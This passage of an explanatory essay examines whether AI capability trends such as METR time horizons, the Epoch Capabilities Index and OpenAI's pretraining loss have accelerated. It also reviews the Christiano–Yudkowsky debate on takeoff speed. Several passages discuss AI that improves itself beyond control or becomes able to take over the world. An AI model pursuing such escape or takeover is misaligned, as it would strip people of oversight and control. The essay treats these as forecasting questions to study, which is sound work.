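Their curve probably implies a ceiling of roughly 3.4 hours, which can be tested against later models. The ceiling L is twice the curve's value at the inflection, since the formula gives h = L/2 when t = t₀. On METR's original scale, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve typically misses the data by about five minutes, so its value at the inflection in early June was probably a little over 100 minutes.

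Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed this ceiling. METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but Ge and colleagues did not include the model. This estimate was weak evidence because its confidence interval ran from about 2 to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 provided much stronger evidence. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours and later corrected this to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The correction fixed a statistical error that had inflated recent models' horizons. These figures use METR's revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but the same increase would raise the ceiling only to about 5.3 hours.

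Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. METR added its 16-hour warning on the same day as this model, which suggests that Mythos was near or beyond that limit. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* extrapolated a time horizon of around 40 hours, although METR's longest task takes only 30 hours. The exact figure is unknown, but growth clearly did not level off at the ceiling the logistic fit had predicted.

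Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues minimize squared errors in minutes, so missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counts for more than missing GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes entirely. As a result, the latest models largely determine their curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits is not fair and present theirs as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

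They also make a stronger argument, which does not depend on the June 2025 date, that an exponential trend can be made up of several S-curves. In their second model, a language model's basic abilities and its trained reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the two multiply. When one levels off, rapid growth in the other can keep the total rising. On this view, extending the exponential means predicting that researchers will keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning. Progress in computer chips shows that such a succession can last for decades, but a fitted line does not guarantee the next breakthrough. This model puts the inflection for reasoning in June 2026, just after METR's last measurement.

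Growth could also become faster than exponential. A system that could do everything people do could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. METR considers this a good argument that the trend will eventually steepen. It also notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on how steep the curve becomes. Changing that assumption can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

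### What the vertical axis measures

Each equal step on METR's graph multiplies human time by the same factor, but may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of this relationship, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their method also predicted success on tasks outside the fitted data better than METR's did.

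This may exaggerate progress in 2023 and 2024, when leading models crossed the flat stretch, but it doesn't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, already above that stretch, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential. Their own estimates of ability, rescaled to match METR's graph, produced an almost identical plot. But they warn that tasks longer than the current ones could contain another flat stretch or a steep one.

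Some critics go further and argue that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of ten degrees is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the Celsius scale, but nobody has shown that any measure of capability works this way. If task length in hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. That step is a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. A student who progresses from one-second sums to month-long problems is doing tasks about 600,000 times longer, but few people would call that student 600,000 times better at mathematics.

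This objection defeats the claim that AI capability itself is growing exponentially. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of task length in hours, because whether a model can complete half of a specified set of 100-hour tasks by a given date is a question of fact, whatever units we use for capability.

Such a forecast still applies only to tasks like the ones measured. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in one popular coding benchmark.

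### Whether progress has accelerated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation differently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, using the same method as exam boards that compare pupils who sat different papers. The method assumes a model's result depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both together. When models saturate an easy benchmark, harder ones still separate them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the size of a point depends on the assumed relationship between capability and score.

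Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a trend break in the ECI and three other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following months. Growth had accelerated in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For these three, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

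The three results are not fully independent. All rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because computers can check the answers. Many of the newer benchmarks also test multi-step reasoning, so they may magnify the gains of models built for it. The WeirdML result fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

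In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before them. No model released between early June and mid-August had beaten Claude Fable 5. More than three months had also passed between the records of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and growth continued afterwards, so the recent gap may not be the slowdown that Ge and colleagues predicted.

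That line follows whichever company is ahead. The blogger nostalgebraist has pointed out that it joins separate speed-ups at different companies. Google's best score rose by 7.2 points between June and November 2025, but by only 4.1 over the next nine months. Anthropic's best rose by 18.0 points between August 2025 and June 2026, while the overall record rose by 12.5. Anthropic started 5.6 points behind, so a good part of its rapid progress was catching up. The frontier can therefore look smooth even when progress at individual companies changes sharply, and a speed-up at one company need not mean that the whole field has accelerated.

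This affects how to read the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

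The estimated speed-up also depends on the chosen starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports estimates of the change in slope that Anthropic published in April 2026. A break at Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.86 times, while a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 4.28 times.

Some of METR's evidence does not depend on these slopes. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that they tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AI assistance is the main cause, other companies with similar models should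 speed up too, and the overall ECI record should eventually rise faster than 14 points a year. In June 2026 the record was still within one point of that 14-point-a-year trend.

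## Whether smooth trends mean gradual change: Christiano and Yudkowsky

A measure of AI can follow a smooth trend for years while AI's effects on the world arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky has long argued about this with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. They disagree about whether takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, will be gradual. A gradual takeoff would give people warning and let them practise on weaker systems first, whereas an abrupt one would require any safety methods to be ready before the first dangerous system exists.

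### Christiano's doubling test

In the 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and doubling it in four would require growth of 19% a year. Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

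A takeoff can pass this test and still be very fast. Suppose that people produce 100 units a year and AI's output triples every year. Four years before AI catches up with people, it produces about one unit, so the total is 101. The total is 200 when AI catches up and 400 a year later, which is the first one-year doubling. If human output also grew slightly, the total would already have doubled over the four years before that, so the takeoff would count as slow even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to 75% in five years. Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

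Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the final one, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. If a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed it. Many rich competitors would be looking for such opportunities, so few would go unused. AI Impacts found a low base rate of large jumps, which supports Christiano, though he accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

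A smooth curve can also accelerate. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that, for most of history, the world's population had grown faster the larger it was, as one would expect if more people have more ideas. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a similar model to about 12,000 years of world output. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the next four take 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 and 1.6 years, and the first one-year doubling begins about 48 years from the start. That curve passes Christiano's test. A forecaster who fits only the last 70 years, when growth was fairly steady, would instead predict that output keeps doubling every 25 years.

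The economist Robin Hanson sees the same history as a series of exponentials, with a much faster one taking over when farming began and again when industry began. If he is right, a faster exponential could begin with little warning. AI Impacts applied a version of Christiano's test to the long-run record, and the likely exceptions it found are in the early history of farming, one of them between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

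### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky replies that people can nearly always find a smooth line afterwards, but to forecast with one, they need to know beforehand which line will stay smooth and which point on it matters. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

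In a 2021 online dialogue with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 successors, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yet a graph of the multiplication factor, the number of successors per neutron, would show only a tiny, smooth change between the two cases.

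Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He expected AI to double the field's rate of progress at some point. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. If one system could improve itself beyond control in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the takeoff would have started with that one. Yudkowsky objected that the mediocre AI might come only five days before the great one, rather than five years.

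He also rejected world output as the measure. Regulation keeps useful inventions out of the economy for years, so he expected output to stay near its trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass the economy. In that case, even people who watched the economic data carefully could get no warning.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar in design, but only humans have reached the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities were available but unused, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful and will take such improvements as soon as they can. Yudkowsky answered that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either, yet a brain shaped by making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general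 enough for it. This shows that a modest change in design can open up many abilities together, but not that thousands of researchers looking for such a change would miss all the intermediate versions. Astral Codex Ten ended up giving the analogy little weight.

In a later conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the game of Go, a closer comparison for which there are numbers. Before DeepMind's AlphaGo, Go programs had gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's later AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five. Christiano first estimated that this was five or six years ahead of the trend, then reworked the figures and settled on about ten.

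Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the measure with hindsight because it made progress look smooth. Christiano pointed out that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so hindsight could not explain it. But a forecaster who had used the graph would still have missed a jump equal to ten years of progress. Christiano attributed the jump to a lack of earlier investment, since hardly anybody had spent money on Go until DeepMind put a large team on it. He expected fewer surprises in an industry that already spends heavily on the main route to better AI. Yudkowsky thought that the decisive invention could still come from a neglected part of a well-funded field, as the first atomic pile did. So far, the leading AI systems have come from the most heavily funded line of research, large language models, as Christiano expected.

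Coding assistants gave a more mixed result. Christiano guessed that the value of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most $160 million by 2025. Yudkowsky would not commit to a forecast, but said that if any product's income leaped, he would look for it in a lightly regulated business like this one. By November 2025, six months after its general release, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano's growth rate was much too low, but weaker coding assistants had been on sale for years by then, so his view that improvement would be gradual held up better than his estimate.

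### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. As Yudkowsky remarked in the comments on their dialogue, both tend to predict the near future by extending straight lines where these exist. Their theories differ most about events after which nobody would care about collecting on a bet.

They did find one question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems, missing only the hardest, and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold.

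Yudkowsky won, but the result should change few minds about takeoff. An observer who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky's odds 67% of the weight. Had AI failed, that weight would have dropped only from 50% to 48%, because both men thought gold was unlikely. The bet was also about how soon AI would win gold, not how suddenly. In 2024 DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. A slightly worse version had therefore appeared a year earlier, as Christiano predicts.

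### OpenAI's loss curve

In the 2021 dialogue, Christiano asked whether graphs of a model's loss would look distinctive when AI reached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky left the question open. He thought the decisive technology might produce no big jump on existing tasks and instead improve faster on tasks that were not yet popular.

Five years later OpenAI published a graph of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. If it gives the correct next token probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.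 OpenAI reported the log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on one sample of its own code.

In 2024 and 2025, many people claimed that pretraining had hit a wall. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling it up had plateaued. This was roughly true of OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that their loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the plateau didn't last. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than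 it fell in the previous three years. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times.

AI may have caused the break by helping with the research. METR had already attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance. However, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, which suggests that the largest effect is still to come. nostalgebraist also doubts that AI assistance explains Anthropic's speed-up. Growth in OpenAI's capability scores roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause, and growth in Anthropic's roughly doubled a year later. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training for reasoning later than OpenAI.

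A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition together. If OpenAI had fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas and used computing power it had been unable to use before, the loss would have dropped quickly without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

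As the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out, the break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Another concern is that the graph does not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a newer model could look worse than it was. This might have made the early line too flat and so exaggerated the ratio of 7.1, but it could hardly have caused a break in 2026, two years later.

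Anthropic's data fit the catching-up explanation best. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had less to catch up on, since its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. But the companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

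### Why ability did not follow the same line

If loss measured ability, the ECI and METR's own capability index should also have turned upwards in early 2026, but neither did. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost the same. The researchers offer as a possible explanation that OpenAI's models improved mainly through lower loss in some periods and mainly through better use of output tokens in others, so the scores could rise steadily while the loss fell unevenly.

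The clearest evidence for it comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Lorica reports that they had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts the next token, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns afterwards.

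Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says that limiting it would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can also make models more dangerous.

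Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that a line that has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two. But it argues that nobody can say what level of perplexity corresponds to a given skill at chess, let alone to the ability to kill everyone. Moravec's forecast also left a gap between the quantity it extrapolated and the abilities that would result.

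This goes a little too far as a general claim about AI. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI correctly predicted its score on part of a coding test by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Developers can sometimes forecast a model's score on an existing test if smaller models already have some success on it. That is a much more limited ability than predicting when a model will do something no model has done before.

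### Mathematics in 2026

Less than a year after the Olympiad gold medals, AI began settling famous open problems. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By the end of November, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI, and an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. In early December, another OpenAI result disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, as Techkoll reports.

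Christiano can point to the intermediate steps. AI won silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, then solved a problem that had been open for 80 years, and later one that had been open for more than 160. Each system had a weaker predecessor, and competing companies reached similar levels within months of each other. Anyone following the benchmarks could see that AI's mathematical ability was growing quickly.

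Yudkowsky can point out that the benchmarks didn't show when the famous problems would be solved. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's graph that the Navier–Stokes solution came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from a model that shared its pretraining. The model that solved it is therefore probably on the published loss curve, but nobody had predicted that such problems would become solvable at that point. For working mathematicians, most of the change came within about six months.

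World output doesn't yet show which of them is right. Mathematical proofs add almost nothing to output, so AI could completely transform mathematics without bringing the world closer to the four-year doubling Christiano predicts. He would expect the same abilities to spread into chip design, factories and AI research, and to raise growth noticeably well before AI can do everything. Yudkowsky would expect regulation and slow adoption to keep most of these abilities from showing up in economic data until it is too late for the data to help.
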